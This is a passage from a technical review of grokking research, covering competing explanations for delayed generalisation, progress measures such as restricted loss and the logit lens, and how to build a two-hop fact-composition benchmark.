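Two controls support the view that a high norm causes the delay. Rescaling to the usual norm at every step caused no delay, so the rescaling itself was not responsible. A single rescaling, after which the norm could move freely, changed the time by only about 15%, so the norm has to stay high to have much effect.

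Larger weights make each update relatively smaller, which is a possible objection to treating the norm itself as the cause of the delay. Truong and colleagues attribute a view of this kind to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), which calls the causal link between norm and delay unclear. But the time grew nineteenfold from the lowest to the highest held norm, while an update of fixed size became only about 35% smaller relative to the weights. Raising the learning rate eightfold cut the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

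The law holds in fewer cases than its title suggests. Below the usual norm, the speed-up is no greater than stronger weight decay would give. On sparse parity, where the label is whether an odd number of a few chosen bits are 1, the delay at high norms is also no longer than weak weight decay would give.

The most important exception is layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that rescales each vector to a fixed size, so that enlarging the weights before it has little effect on the output. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalisation, holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Without layer normalisation, the delay again followed the exponential law, with an exponent of about 15. The norm seems to matter when it controls the size of the network's outputs, and the law is not a reliable way to predict delays in a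 normalised transformer.

### From fixed to learned features

A network's features are the quantities that it computes from an input on the way to an answer. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a grokking network first fits its training data with nearly the same random features it started with, and learns useful ones only later. Close to its starting weights w₀, a network's output for an input x is approximately

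f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) at the initial weights w₀ acts as a fixed list of features, and training only adjusts the coefficient of each one. This can fit the training set, but it generalises only if the random features happen to suit the task. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

Kumar and colleagues control the balance by multiplying the network's output by a factor s. To raise the final output by 1, the output before scaling only has to change by 1/s. With s = 100, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. With a small s, the weights have to move further and the network learns features from the start.

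The main example is a quadratic function of D input numbers. Learning it takes on the order of D² examples with fixed features and on the order of D with learned features. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. With a training set between those sizes, a lazy network fits the data early and generalises late. Increasing s lengthened the delay, and decreasing s eliminated it.

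Grokking also requires starting features that match the labels poorly, but not too poorly. When Kumar and colleagues chose labels that closely matched the random features, training and test loss fell together. With a poorer match the network grokked, and with a very poor match it never generalised from the available data.

Lowering s also removed the delay in settings that other researchers had used as evidence for different explanations. On MNIST, it removed the delay caused by enlarged starting weights without changing the starting norm. It did the same in a one-layer transformer on modular addition, at s = 0.15. On this view, large starting weights cause grokking because they make training lazy, and a large norm is only one of several possible causes of lazy training. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists other changes that should shorten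 the delay, such as scaling the targets up or the inputs down.

Lyu and colleagues explain why the change can be sudden. Suppose that a network starts with its weights multiplied by a large number A. Weight decay shrinks this factor to about Ae^(−λt) after time t, while the direction of the weights hardly changes. The output contains the factor (Ae^(−λt))^L. As long as that is large, a minute change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the features stay nearly fixed. The factor falls to 1 at

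t = ln(A)/λ

and the lazy solution then breaks down. The proof covers smooth networks in the limit of large A and small weight decay. It shows that the network matches the fixed-feature solution until just before this time, and shortly afterwards reaches a candidate for the solution with the smallest weights. The formula has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok*, so experiments that vary only the weight decay or the starting weights cannot separate the two accounts.

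In one of their examples, the task is to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. In the lazy phase, the model reproduced the entries it had seen and put zero in every other cell. It fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million steps.

The theory also allows for the opposite of grokking, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. On a task designed so that the fixed features gave the right answers, a network's test accuracy reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes. Unlike ungrokking, misgrokking requires no change in the training data, so longer training alone can lose a good solution.

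Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, apply a related idea to attention. A transformer can add two numbers only if attention carries both to the position where the model outputs the answer. Once the feed-forward block has memorised the training answers, little error remains to correct attention. In their analysis, the gradient that reaches attention is at most proportional to the square root of the loss, so reducing the loss from 1 to a millionth lowers this limit a thousandfold.

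Their runs on addition modulo 113 matched this account. The gradient collapsed after memorisation, and attention settled on the two numbers before test accuracy rose. Adding a penalty that pulled attention towards those numbers shortened the delay, which was roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's strength. But the penalty requires knowing in advance which tokens matter.

Hidajat and colleagues also held the feed-forward norm at a suitable value while forcing attention onto uninformative tokens, and test accuracy stayed at chance. This shows that a suitable norm is not sufficient for generalisation, but if the forced attention excludes both numbers, the rest of the network receives the same input for every equation and could not beat chance at any norm.

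### Slingshots and rounding errors

Other explanations attribute the delay to the optimiser or to the computer's arithmetic. Vimal Thilak and colleagues proposed the slingshot mechanism in 2022. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* summarises it as jumps in generalisation that accompany periods of unstable training, in which the weight norm grows rapidly. Adam can produce such instability because it divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. When recent gradients have been tiny, this division can turn a small gradient into a large step. The loss then spikes, and the network may reach weights that generalise better.

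Gromov, and later Kumar and colleagues, observed grokking under plain gradient descent, which has no such division, so slingshots are not the general cause of grokking. Varma and colleagues also report that most of their networks grokked without slingshots. Slingshots could still trigger generalisation in some Adam runs, particularly those without weight decay.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* attributes the delay to logits that grow without limit. After memorisation, a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, which leaves its answers unchanged. The paper's ⊥Grad method works by blocking this growth.

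The growth can also stop learning. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding anything below about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. If the right answer's logit exceeds each of the others by more than about 17, their contributions are lost to rounding. The computed probability is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, and the signal to raise the right answer's logit disappears. The paper calls this softmax collapse, after the function that converts logits into probabilities. It reports that replacing softmax with a function that avoids this problem allowed networks to grok without regularisation.

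This explains why some runs without weight decay never generalise. It can't cause every delay, because networks trained on squared error, like those of Gromov and of Kumar and colleagues, have no softmax in their loss and still grok.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is its reliance on weight decay. Without weight decay, nothing in their toy model favours the more efficient circuit. They speculate, without testing it, that gradient descent has its own weaker tendency towards efficient solutions, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows as weight decay falls but still happens without any.

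*Omnigrok* gives mixed evidence on whether generalisation requires weight decay. In a small artificial task with enlarged starting weights, networks without weight decay never generalised. The molecule network did generalise without it, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark infer that some form of implicit regularisation acted on it.

Kumar and colleagues provide a more direct counterexample, which shows that grokking does not require a falling weight norm. They trained a two-layer perceptron on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm was rising. With cross-entropy, this would be weak evidence, because growing confidence alone enlarges the weights. But they used squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so the evidence is stronger.

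The feature-learning account doesn't require weight decay, since gradients alone can slowly move a network from lazy to rich training. But weight decay makes the change more abrupt. Lyu and colleagues found that a network trained without it still generalised perfectly in the end, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also describes the transition without weight decay as later and less sharp.

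### What each account predicts

In the table below, a dash means that the account makes no definite prediction.

| Intervention | Circuit efficiency | Weight size | Late feature learning | Slingshots or rounding | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the data below the threshold after grokking | Accuracy collapses at a size independent of weight decay | — | — | — | Collapse, at almost the same size for every weight decay |
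| Hold the norm 15% above its usual value | — | Longer delay, or no grokking if the norm is a strict threshold | Longer delay if outputs grow too | — | About 3.3 times longer in a perceptron; weak effect with layer normalisation |
| Scale down the output, keeping the starting weights | — | No change | Shorter delay | — | Delay disappears |
| Turn off weight decay | No grokking without another source of pressure | No grokking without another source of pressure | Grokking, but later and more gradual | Slingshots trigger it, or rounding stops it | Some networks grok, usually later |
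| Replace Adam with plain gradient descent | Still groks | Still groks | Still groks | No grokking if slingshots are the cause | Still groks |
| Block updates that only rescale the weights | — | — | — | Shorter delay | Training and test accuracy rise almost together |

Circuit efficiency and late feature learning are compatible explanations, because the first concerns which solution weight decay eventually favours and the second concerns why the network reaches it late. In the feature-learning account, weight size is one cause of lazy training. The experiments that held the weight norm fixed are consistent with this, since the norm had a strong effect only where it set the scale of the outputs. Rounding errors can interrupt any of these processes. The evidence rules out the stronger claims that a network must reach one particular norm, that its norm must fall, and that grokking requires slingshots.

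The cause of slow rule learning in transformers is less settled. Varma and colleagues expect that something other than large starting weights causes it on arithmetic tasks. Kumar and colleagues eliminated the delay in a transformer by scaling down its output, which suggests that lazy training was the cause. But with a smaller output scale, the network needs larger weights to reach the same confidence, and weight decay acts more strongly on larger weights, so the experiment may have changed both the laziness of training and the effect of weight decay. In Kumar and colleagues' two-layer perceptron, the output scale controlled the delay even without weight decay. Varying the output scale of a transformer without weight decay would help to separate the two explanations.

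## Measuring progress before test accuracy rises

During the plateau, a network that will soon generalise can have the same training and held-out accuracy as one that never will. Many other quantities change around the time of grokking, but a quantity is useful as a forecast only if it changes before held-out accuracy does and does not change in the same way in runs that never generalise. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) proposes judging such measures by a fixed alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate and a lead time. Few of the measures below have all three.

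### Addition as rotation

The best-understood measures come from a network whose algorithm researchers worked out in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with strong weight decay. The network fitted its training data early and generalised after roughly 10,000 epochs, each a single training step.

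The model had learned to treat numbers as rotations. With a modulus of 7, for example, the number n becomes n sevenths of a full turn. Adding 3 and 5 means turning by three sevenths and then five sevenths, for a total of eight sevenths. This ends at the same place as one seventh, so 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7.

The network stores each rotation as a cosine and a sine. If w = 2π/7, the embeddings supply cos(3w) = −0.90, sin(3w) = 0.43, cos(5w) = −0.22 and sin(5w) = −0.97. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them with the identity

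cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

which gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, the cosine of one seventh of a turn. A similar identity gives the sine. The output layer then turns back by each candidate answer c and scores it by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when nothing remains of the rotation.

The first column of scores below uses this frequency. The next two use circles on which each number's angle is two or three times as large.

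| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer. Adding frequencies widens the gap, as in Gromov's construction, because the right answer scores highest on every frequency, while the wrong answers that score well differ from one frequency to another. Using several frequencies matters more with a modulus of 113, where the best wrong answer scores 0.998 on any single frequency. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 available frequencies.

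They tested this explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything outside the five lowered it by 70%. These results are stronger evidence than the wave patterns in the weights, since a network could contain such patterns without using them.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned the two kinds of deletion into progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies and a constant remain in the logits. It falls as the rule becomes able to produce the answers on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. The network can still produce memorised answers fairly well without those frequencies, so excluded loss rises when the network starts to rely on the rule for examples it had memorised.

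| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network therefore built the rule over about 8,000 epochs while its test loss barely moved. The sudden improvement came in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

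Accuracy doesn't show gradual progress because it depends only on which answer has the highest logit. Suppose the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer to one held-out sum a logit lead of 6 over the right answer. If the generalising circuit's lead for the right answer grows steadily from 0 to 10, accuracy on that sum stays at zero until the lead passes 6, then jumps to one. If many held-out sums have similar leads, the model starts getting them right at about the same time. Cleanup makes this happen sooner by also shrinking the wrong answer's lead.

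### What one must know in advance

Nobody could have calculated the restricted loss when that run reached epoch 5,000, because the five key frequencies came from the finished network. The curves were reconstructed later from saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says that researchers usually derive such a measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that they can't predict when the jump will come, and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

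Knowing the type of rule but not the exact frequencies helps somewhat in measuring progress. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how far the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, whichever ones those were, but this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) cites work by Sivasankar in which a different frequency-based measure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking.

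Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. The digit embeddings in Ootani's 11,856-parameter transformer never formed a circle, although its outputs were periodic when it generalised. A measure based on circular embeddings would have shown no progress, even though the network generalised.

### Logit lens and causal patching

Two-hop tasks avoid part of this problem. The experimenter chose the facts, so the bridge entity (Michelle in the earlier example) is known before training starts. Researchers can use two methods to check whether the network represents this entity internally, even while its final answers are still wrong. Wang and colleagues used both on their transformer.

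The logit lens reads an intermediate state as if it were the network's final output. For the query (Barack, wife, born in), one can use it as follows:

1. Run the network and save the vector at each position after each layer.
2. Take one of these vectors, such as the one at "wife" after the fourth of eight layers, and pass it directly to the output step, skipping the remaining layers.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary by the resulting scores and note Michelle's place.
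4. Repeat this for other layers, other queries and later checkpoints.

If Michelle rises in the ranking from one checkpoint to the next, the model is probably learning the first hop. The method works because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it received, so middle and final vectors share roughly the same coordinates. Because the coordinates may not match exactly, a poor rank can mean that the network represents Michelle in a form the output step can't decode. A high rank doesn't show that the later layers use that representation.

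Causal patching tests whether they do. It replaces an intermediate state with one from another input and checks whether the answer changes:

1. Run the network on (Barack, wife, born in), for which the right answer is 1964.
2. Run it on (Bill, wife, born in), for which the bridge entity is Hillary and the answer is 1947. Save the vector at "wife" after the fourth layer.
3. Run the first query again, but insert the saved vector at the same position and layer. Let the remaining layers finish the computation.
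4. Record how far the scores move from 1964 towards 1947.

A large shift means the later layers depend on what this vector contains, though that could be something other than the wife's identity. A good control is to insert the vector from (Malia, mother, born in), whose bridge entity is also Michelle, which should leave the answer at 1964. The layer also matters, because replacing the last vector before the output always changes the answer and so provides no evidence about the first hop.

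Scores show progress better than final answers do. A patch may raise the score of 1947 substantially without changing accuracy, because some third year still ranks first.

### Measures that need no algorithm

For a new task, the intermediate results may be unknown. Several measures need only the weights, the loss or the labels, and the evidence for them as forecasts is mixed:

| Measure | Advance warning, or only a companion of grokking? |
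|---|---|
| Weight norm | Usually a companion; it can fall late or even rise |
| Oscillation of the early training loss | Possible warning within 400 steps, not yet separated from the effect of the settings |
| Sensitivity to the order of two batches | Early warning, but it also grows in runs that never generalise |
| Separation between answer classes | Warning in the runs tested; false-alarm rate unclear |
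| Concentration of weight updates | Separates finished runs; the comparison uses values from after grokking |

The weight norm is the easiest measure to record. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and faster during cleanup. But a smooth fall doesn't identify which run will generalise. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared perceptrons of the same depth trained on different amounts of data and found that their norm curves largely overlapped, although the perceptrons generalised differently. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay grokked modular addition and subtraction while their norms rose throughout, as did the norm of Kumar and colleagues' perceptron.

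How fast the norm falls may be more useful than the norm itself. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm at the point of memorisation had almost no correlation (0.06) with the time to generalise, but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. The sample contained only runs that generalised, so it can't show whether the speed distinguishes them from runs that are stuck.

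Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, compared the norm with a measure of how well the network separates the answers. Each held-out equation produces a vector just before the output layer, and the equations with the same answer form a class. The measure, called ILDR, is

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own centre)

ILDR is low while equations with the same answer are scattered, and it rises as they gather into distinct clusters. Golwala set one alarm for when ILDR reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and another for when the norm fell below 75% of its value at that step. Over eight seeds on multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR alarm came on average 950 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%, and the norm alarm came 450 steps after accuracy passed that level.

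Golwala concludes that the norm consistently lags. Yet in the single run on S5, the norm alarm came at step 7,600, after the ILDR alarm at 5,400 but 12,600 steps before accuracy passed 95%. The order also depends on the thresholds, because an alarm set at a 10% fall in the norm would have come earlier than one set at 25%. All eight seeds on multiplication generalised, so they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. Accuracy may also have already been climbing towards 95% during some of the lead time.

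The earliest proposed warning sign of grokking is in the training loss. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of each loss curve and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, which is essentially their variance. A map of this energy across the settings looked similar to a map of validation accuracy at step 10,000.

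If the relationship holds, stopping failed runs early would save most of the compute they use. But learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalising, so the maps could match even if the oscillations added no information beyond the settings themselves. A stricter test would be to fix the settings, vary the random seed and check whether the runs with stronger oscillations are the ones that generalise. Notsawo and colleagues also found that large learning rates can increase oscillations without producing grokking, so a simple threshold on oscillation strength is unreliable.

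Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Xu takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this from the same starting weights in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two endpoints divided by the product of the step lengths. It is large where the loss surface curves strongly. Xu treats a defect above both 20 and ten times its starting value as an early warning of grokking.

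Xu tested this on SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Of the 12 runs that grokked, 11 triggered the alarm before they generalised and one never triggered it. The alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalisation came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000, so the alarm is little help in predicting how long to wait.

Xu fits the lead time as proportional to the grokking time to the power 1.18, and takes exponents above 1 on three kinds of task as a sign of a universal property. A simpler possible explanation is that the alarm comes at nearly the same early step in every run. Because the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, that alone would make the fitted exponent slightly above 1. The alarm can also be false, because curvature grew 30- to 50-fold even in runs that did not grok in Xu's arithmetic experiments.

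*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) includes runs that failed to grok. It measures how far the weight updates concentrate in a few directions. This measure changed sharply in all 12 grokking runs and in only 1 of the 24 others. However, 18 of those 24 had no weight decay. The harder comparison is with the six that had weight decay and still failed to grok, and one of those gave a false alarm. The paper calculates the size of the change by comparing early values with values from after grokking, which distinguishes finished runs well but doesn't establish a lead time before grokking.

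### Readings taken at the jump

The network may still be changing after accuracy has risen, but researchers often measure its internal structure when accuracy first jumps and treat the result as a property of the finished solution. Truong, who also led the experiments that held the weight norm fixed, examined this shortcut.

The audit uses effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads:

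effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of the squared size that lies in direction i. Vectors spread evenly over ten directions have an effective rank of 10, and vectors along a single line have a rank of 1. A low rank in the embeddings suggests a simple, organised solution.

Truong trained two-layer perceptrons on addition modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the weight norm at different levels. In the runs that grokked fastest, the rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% and about 7 at the end. Across the norm levels that led to full generalisation, the rank at 90% test accuracy was typically three to five times its final value. After test accuracy jumped, the rank took a median of 18,000 steps to finish falling, about as long as the network had taken to grok.

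Measuring rank at the jump could also miss differences that appeared with further training. At two neighbouring norm levels, the ranks at the jump were 46 and 48, but the first later fell only to 42 while the second fell to 12.

In a transformer without layer normalisation, the overstatement was smaller, about 1.3 to 1.5 times, but the median wait was 27,000 steps. When layer normalisation was added to a similar transformer, the share of compression completed by the jump fell from 87% to 25%. That comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

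These results fit Nanda and colleagues' finding that accuracy jumps while cleanup is still under way. Truong does not identify any published study that reached a wrong conclusion through the shortcut. The remedy is to keep training after the jump and repeat the measurement until it stops changing. A single flat stretch may not be enough, because in some perceptrons with weak weight decay the rank held steady at about 22 and later fell to 4.

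### When the data do not determine the rule

A network's test accuracy can also stall because the training examples don't determine some of the answers. If the task is small enough, one can check for this without measuring the network's internals. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) used tables of about 100 entries, for which one can list every rule of a given type that fits the training data. The list gives an exact ceiling on the expected accuracy of any predictor on the held-out entries.

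One task was addition modulo 10 with 30 test entries. When training omitted every equation that had a particular number as one operand, the network could only guess at ten of those entries, with about a 14% chance of getting each one right. The ceiling on test accuracy was then 20/30 + (10/30 × 0.14), or about 71%. With three numbers omitted, the network had to guess at all 30 entries, and the ceiling was 14%. None of the 144 runs, which used networks of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters, finished significantly above its ceiling.

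That result mostly confirms that the calculation is correct, since a network can beat a valid ceiling only by luck. Ootani also reports that fewer runs succeeded as the ceiling fell, but success meant reaching 70% accuracy, which was barely possible with one number omitted and required luck when more were omitted. The ceiling is most useful for interpreting a plateau. If a network stops at 70%, it has almost nothing left to learn when the ceiling is 71%, but when the ceiling is 100% it has missed part of a rule that the data determine.

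Ootani's second contribution concerns runs that reach the step limit without generalising. These runs are censored, meaning that their time to generalise is unknown but longer than the limit. Leaving them out makes grokking look faster than it is. Survival analysis includes them, just as it includes patients who are still alive when a medical study ends.

Ootani applied it to a task in which some digits stood for different values as the first and second operand. The conflict between the two codes is the number of swaps needed to make them agree. With no conflict, the smallest network's median time to generalise was 700 epochs. With a conflict of four swaps, only 7 of 12 runs generalised within 15,000 epochs, and the median, counting the other five as censored, was 14,200. At that level of conflict, the 50-million-parameter network failed to generalise in all 12 runs, and in 11 of 12 when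 Ootani tripled the epoch limit.

The amount of conflict can therefore be used before training begins to predict a long delay. However, Ootani enlarged only the networks and kept the tables at 100 entries. For a task with too many inputs to list, the ceiling would have to be estimated, and nobody has yet tested whether an estimate predicts as well as the exact value.

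## Building a two-hop test of composition

Ordinary text is a poor test of whether a model can chain facts that appeared only separately in its training data, because nobody can list every passage where two facts occurred together. Wang and colleagues therefore generated random facts and chose which ones would appear in chains during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, and the steps below include some details from their description.

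### The procedure

1. Create 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each one is a single token with no meaning of its own.
2. Give every entity 20 outgoing facts. For each fact, choose a relation that the entity does not have yet and a random entity for it to point to. This makes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 atomic facts.
3. Shuffle the facts and split them 95 to 5, into 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts.
4. List every chain of two facts in which the first fact ends at the entity where the second begins.
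5. From the chains that contain only ID facts, set 3,000 aside for testing and draw 273,600 of the rest at random for training.
6. Combine all 40,000 atomic facts, including the OOD ones, with the 273,600 compositions. The training set then has 313,600 examples.
7. Train the model to predict the final entity. For an atomic fact the input is an entity and one relation, and for a composition it is an entity and two relations. The bridge entity never appears in a composition.

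The facts must be split before they are combined into chains. If a random 5% of the chains were held out instead, nearly every fact in them would also occur in training chains, and the test would no longer be OOD. Each entity's 20 relations must be distinct because a repeated relation could give a query two right answers.

The random endpoints remove a clue that real facts contain. With real facts, a model can guess a year from "born in" alone. Here a relation can lead to any entity, and each relation occurs in about 200 facts, so a model that had learned only which entities each relation leads to would be right about once in 200 guesses.

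Wang and colleagues used a transformer with 8 layers, 12 attention heads and vectors of 768 numbers. It has about 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, or 180 per training example, which gives it plenty of room to memorise. They trained it with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1, a batch size of 512 and 2,000 warm-up steps. Their runs took up to 96 hours.

These settings shrink each weight by only 0.001% per step, a hundred times less than in the starting configuration for arithmetic tables. Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made generalisation happen earlier, so the low weight decay may explain part of the long delay in their results.

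### Four kinds of query

The small graph below has six facts around one bridge entity. Single lines mark ID facts and double lines mark OOD facts. (Marian is Michelle's mother.)

```
Barack ---wife------> +----------+ ---born in----> 1964
Marian ---daughter--> | Michelle | ---home town--> Chicago
Malia  ===mother====> +----------+ ===brother====> Craig
```

Suppose that the training set contains all six facts and two compositions, (Barack, wife, home town) → Chicago and (Marian, daughter, born in) → 1964. Every ID fact has then appeared in a chain, and neither OOD fact has. The remaining chains supply one test query of each kind, named after the source of the first hop and then the source of the second:

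| Kind | Example query | Answer | Chains in the full graph | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-ID | (Barack, wife, born in) | 1964 | about 722,000 | near 100% |
| OOD-ID | (Malia, mother, born in) | 1964 | about 38,000 | above 80% |
| ID-OOD | (Barack, wife, brother) | Craig | about 38,000 | near zero |
| OOD-OOD | (Malia, mother, brother) | Craig | about 2,000 | near zero |

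Each of the 40,000 facts leads to an entity with 20 outgoing facts, so there are 800,000 chains. Under the 95/5 split, both hops are ID in 0.95 × 0.95 of them and both are OOD in 0.05 × 0.05. The accuracies come from Zhang and colleagues' standard training run.

All four queries pass through Michelle because the split divides facts rather than entities. Michelle appears as a bridge entity in training, and the model has memorised that Craig is her brother, but it has never had to use that fact after identifying her through a first hop.

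Wang and colleagues' OOD test contained only OOD-OOD queries, so it could not show which hop caused the failures. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) added the two mixed kinds, ID-OOD and OOD-ID. In their runs, the model learned ID-ID queries first and OOD-ID queries considerably later, but consistently failed when the second hop was an OOD fact. Zhang and colleagues found the same order.

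A single pooled score would hide this pattern. A model might answer every ID-ID query, 80% of the OOD-ID queries and none of the others. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of query, it would score 45%, which looks like a half-learned rule. On a random sample of all the chains left out of training, it would score 91%, because 85% of those chains are ID-ID. Neither score shows that the model fails whenever the second hop is new to composition.

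The size of the OOD set also affects the result. Ye and colleagues raised the OOD share of the facts while keeping the total fixed. The model still learned to answer OOD-ID queries when 20% of the facts were OOD, but at 50% or 70% it learned only ID-ID queries. A failure on OOD-ID queries can therefore come from the split, so a share of 5 to 20% is safer.

A very small share, however, leaves few OOD-OOD queries to test. Zhang and colleagues had 1,987, close to the expected 2,000. Ye and colleagues list 3,000 for a graph of the same shape, which should contain fewer, so that count is probably nominal or includes repeats. Because accuracy is near zero, the difference does not affect their conclusion.

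### Results with 273,600 training compositions

Wang and colleagues' transformer passed 99% accuracy on both atomic facts and training compositions at around step 14,000, after about 23 passes over the data. Until then, its accuracy on held-out ID compositions never exceeded 9.2%. This is well above chance, but anyone who stopped the run there would have concluded that the model had mostly memorised its answers.

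ID accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps (roughly 700,000 steps, or 1,100 passes). OOD accuracy stayed at zero, even when Wang and colleagues extended the run to 2 million steps.

Missing knowledge cannot explain that score of zero. At 99% accuracy on the atomic facts, the model got at most 400 wrong, so even if every error fell on an OOD fact, it knew at least 80% of the OOD facts. Anyone rebuilding the test should still score the OOD atomic facts separately, because an intermediate composition score, such as 40%, would be hard to interpret without that figure.

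Too little training is harder to rule out. Two million steps is less than three times as long as the model took to master ID compositions, and delays in other grokking experiments have varied far more than that. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence against this explanation with a run of 3.5 million steps, using a batch of 1,024 examples on each of four processors. If the processors worked on separate examples, the model made about 46,000 passes over the data, compared with 3,300 in Wang and colleagues' longest run. Accuracy on ID-OOD and OOD-OOD queries remained near zero. Accuracy could still rise later, but the curves show no sign of it.

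In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) also found OOD accuracy near zero under the original training distribution, using a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations. These replications are not fully independent, since Ye and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' code and Venuto and Venuto extended the original construction code. An error in the shared code is unlikely to explain the failure, because the same code produces near-perfect ID accuracy. Wang and colleagues' transformer also succeeded on OOD facts when it had to compare two entities' attributes, so the architecture does not fail on such facts in every task.

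### What φ measures

The inferred-to-atomic ratio describes how much practice at composition the training set provides:

φ = (ID compositions in training) / (ID atomic facts)

For the run above, φ = 273,600 / 38,000 = 7.2. φ can be at most 722,000 / 38,000 = 19, the average number of ID facts that start from an entity. Dividing φ by 19 gives the share of all possible ID compositions used in training.

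| φ | Compositions in training | Share of all ID compositions | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 516,800 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 448,400 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 380,000 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 243,200 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 38,000 |

Wang and colleagues found that training accuracy saturated within 25,000 steps at every ratio φ they tried. ID accuracy rose sooner as φ increased. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% before training accuracy saturated, so there was effectively no delay in generalisation. OOD accuracy stayed at zero throughout, even when the model was trained on 95% of all ID compositions.

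The test queries at φ = 18 were still absent from training, so the result does not come from leaked answers. But the training set stated 95% of the conclusions, which left the model little to infer. Ye and colleagues argue that a ratio of 7.2 is realistic because real text probably contains more connected facts than isolated ones, but they do not measure the ratio in any real corpus.

φ is also the average number of training chains in which an ID fact serves as the second hop, because every chain has exactly one second hop. With random sampling at φ = 7.2, only about 30 of the 38,000 ID facts would never play that role. At φ = 1, more than a third of them would not, and many queries labelled ID would then need a second hop that the model had never practised. A low ratio therefore weakens the ID test itself, as well as slowing the model down.

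Ye and colleagues tested the effect of this practice directly. They took a checkpoint from the period when ID accuracy was still rising and grouped the test queries by how often their second fact had appeared as a second hop in training. Accuracy was higher on queries whose second fact had appeared in that position more often.

Ye and colleagues trained a model on ID compositions alone, with no atomic facts, and it still learned to answer unseen ID-ID queries. Adding the ID atomic facts made it learn these much earlier. However, a model trained on ID compositions and OOD atomic facts, without the ID atomic facts, never learned the OOD-ID queries. A rebuild that omits the ID atomic facts to save time would therefore lose one of the four results.

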